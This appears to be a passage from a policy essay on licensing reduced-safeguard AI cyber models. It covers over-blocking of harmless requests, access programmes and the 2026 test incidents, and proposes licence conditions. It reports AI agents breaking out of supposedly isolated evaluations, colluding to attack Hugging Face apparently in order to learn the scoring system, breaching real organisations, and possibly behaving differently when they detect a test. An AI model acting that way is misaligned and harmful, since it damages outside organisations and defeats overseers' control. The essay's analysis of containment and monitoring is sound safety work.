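Outside security and biology, public users seem to lose little. Anthropic reports that the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific computing tasks, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%. Programmers whose harmless work resembles an attack are affected most. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5 block more requests that were probably harmless than any of its earlier models did.

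Anthropic would have to restrict a dangerous ability even if nobody was exempt, so the exceptions did not create this problem. They may even protect the public by letting the company serve professional defenders without loosening the safeguards for everyone. But they also give the customers most able to complain another way to get what they need, which leaves a developer with less commercial reason to reduce false alarms for everybody else.

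Most public users don't have to prove their identity to use these models. Those who want to do more advanced security work must provide ID and describe what they do. Independent researchers can qualify for Defense Access, which partly answers the worry that approved lists favour large institutions. However, Help Net Security says individual researchers need a record of reporting flaws, and a student just starting out won't have one.

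The 30-day data storage rule affects more businesses than the exceptions do, because it also covers the public Fable models. Anthropic says the change affects only organisations that previously used its services without storage. A law firm or hospital that chose this arrangement to protect confidential records must now accept storage, obtain an exemption or use another model. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud systems they control, with automated checks for misuse. This would preserve evidence without adding to the sensitive material Anthropic holds.

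### Those left outside

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The Glasswing programme then had about 200 members. An organisation outside the programme benefits when a member repairs software they both use, but nobody else is likely to check the software it wrote for itself. The organisation may also be slow to install updates. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who hasn't installed it yet may briefly face more danger than before.

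Developers have tried to reach some of these organisations in other ways. StateScoop reports that Anthropic offered US state and local governments credits for its public models, separately from Glasswing. Anthropic has also launched free scans for open-source projects. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a plan to build Mythos into security tools that hospitals and utilities already use. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports that OpenAI is offering $1bn in Daybreak credits to defenders who can't afford the programme, with priority for essential services, governments, banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

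Credits don't help an organisation that has nobody to check the results. A small water company may gain more from an engineer who repairs its systems than from a powerful model that lists more problems. Foreign organisations have a further difficulty with Specialized Access, because their protection depends partly on a US government review. When the June controls began to ease, Commerce restored Mythos 5 first to a list of US institutions.

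### Harm from tests in 2026

The best-documented harm to outsiders in 2026 came from organisations testing the models. These testers had legitimate access, and stricter checks on customers would not have stopped them.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring system worked.

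A licence condition that required only isolation might have changed nothing, because OpenAI already treated the agents as isolated. An independent team that tried to get out of the test environment before the agents ran might have found the gap. Live monitoring could have alerted OpenAI to thousands of unexpected messages, and an automatic cut-off could have limited the attack even if it came too late to prevent it.

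On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic sold Opus 4.7 to the public, so a licence that covered only versions with reduced safeguards might not have applied to that model's part in the breaches. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

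An independent check of the network settings before each test would probably have prevented breaches caused by misconfiguration. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would not have prevented them, and it would have no effect until someone noticed a breach. Regular review of test records would help find breaches sooner.

In the third case, AISI's cybersecurity challenge, 10 of 122 runs led to unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Telling the agents which networks they could attack did not prevent these actions, but a technical barrier between the agents and the live internet would have done so if it had worked.

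| Incident | Would checking customers have prevented it? | Condition most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, OpenAI was testing its own agents | An outside attempt to escape the test environment before the agents run |
| Anthropic's three breaches | No, the tests were misconfigured | An independent check of network settings before each test |
| AISI's 122 runs | No, AISI was an authorised tester | A technical block on access to real targets |

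A US licence could not easily bind AISI, which belongs to the British government, but it could forbid American developers from supplying a reduced-safeguard version to any tester without such a block. A model tested in isolation may recognise that the network is artificial and behave differently. Testers who need the live internet could limit the agents to systems whose owners have agreed to take part, and enforce that limit outside the model.

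Anthropic already requires Red Team and Specialized members to have outbound network controls. The incidents suggest that developers and government testers need the same rule for their own work.

### Police access to encrypted messages

Critics of controlled exceptions can point to an older dispute about whether companies should give the police a way to read encrypted messages. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and other leading computer scientists argued against such access. Companies would have to abandon good security practices, such as deleting keys after use. The extra systems would add flaws, and whoever held the keys would become an attractive target. Other governments would demand the same access.

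Some of these warnings apply to AI. A list of accounts with reduced safeguards is an attractive target, and setting different safeguards for different users adds complexity. On Anthropic's business platform, administrators switch on the exception for particular workspaces, so a mistake could give it to the wrong people. Foreign governments may also object to the United States helping decide who gets the strongest defensive tools.

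The comparison fails because the two leaks would expose different things. A stolen police key could open the private messages of people who had done nothing suspicious, including old messages that an attacker had stored. A stolen Mythos account gives the thief a better tool, but it doesn't open other users' conversations or weaken the safeguards on Fable, and the developer can close the account. The comparison would be much closer if a developer gave the public model a secret way to switch off its safeguards, because anyone who discovered it could use it.

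### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA developed EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England.

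EternalBlue is a good comparison for copied weights and stolen lists of flaws, because its owner could not recall it once it was public. The number of patches also overstates how well the public is protected. WannaCry, which used EternalBlue, came two months after Microsoft released a fix, and many victims had not installed it.

Hosted access is different because the attacker has to keep using the developer's servers. The purpose also differs, since the NSA kept the Windows flaw secret to use it, whereas Glasswing partners look for flaws mainly to repair them. But an intelligence agency with an exception might keep some of its findings secret. A stolen model would be worse than EternalBlue in one respect, because Microsoft could protect updated computers by fixing one flaw, but a stolen model could go on finding others.

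### Conditions for an exception

The first condition should be that the developer hosts the model. A holder that needs the weights on its own computers should have to get a separate licence, meet much stricter security requirements, and explain why hosted access won't work. The authority should treat each such installation as possibly irreversible.

Anyone who runs a high-risk test, including the developer, should first have an independent team check that the test is isolated. The network should block access to unapproved targets even if the model does not follow its instructions, and a person outside the test should be able to stop it at once. The same safeguards should apply to tests of public models that give them the means to attack real systems.

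Each exception should cover named users and a particular purpose, and expire unless the authority renews it. At their first renewal, existing Glasswing members should meet the same test as new applicants. The authority could give priority to organisations whose software protects the most people, and stop approving new holders when the additional repairs no longer justify the added risk of a leak. Inspectors should check security controls themselves instead of relying on a company's assurances.

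License holders should keep records that an inspector can read after an incident, even if the developer can't see them. They should promptly report the flaws they find in other people's software, keep the details secure until a fix is ready, and contribute money or engineers to the repairs. A developer should be able to suspend a suspicious account immediately, but the holder should get reasons and a quick appeal, because losing access could leave a hospital or power company exposed.

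The licence should limit how often the public version blocks harmless work and require the developer to publish that rate. It should offer a free route for small organisations and new researchers, and let businesses store their own records where this is safe. The authority should publish how many exceptions exist and how many flaws their holders have repaired, so outsiders can judge whether the public is getting enough protection in return for the risk.
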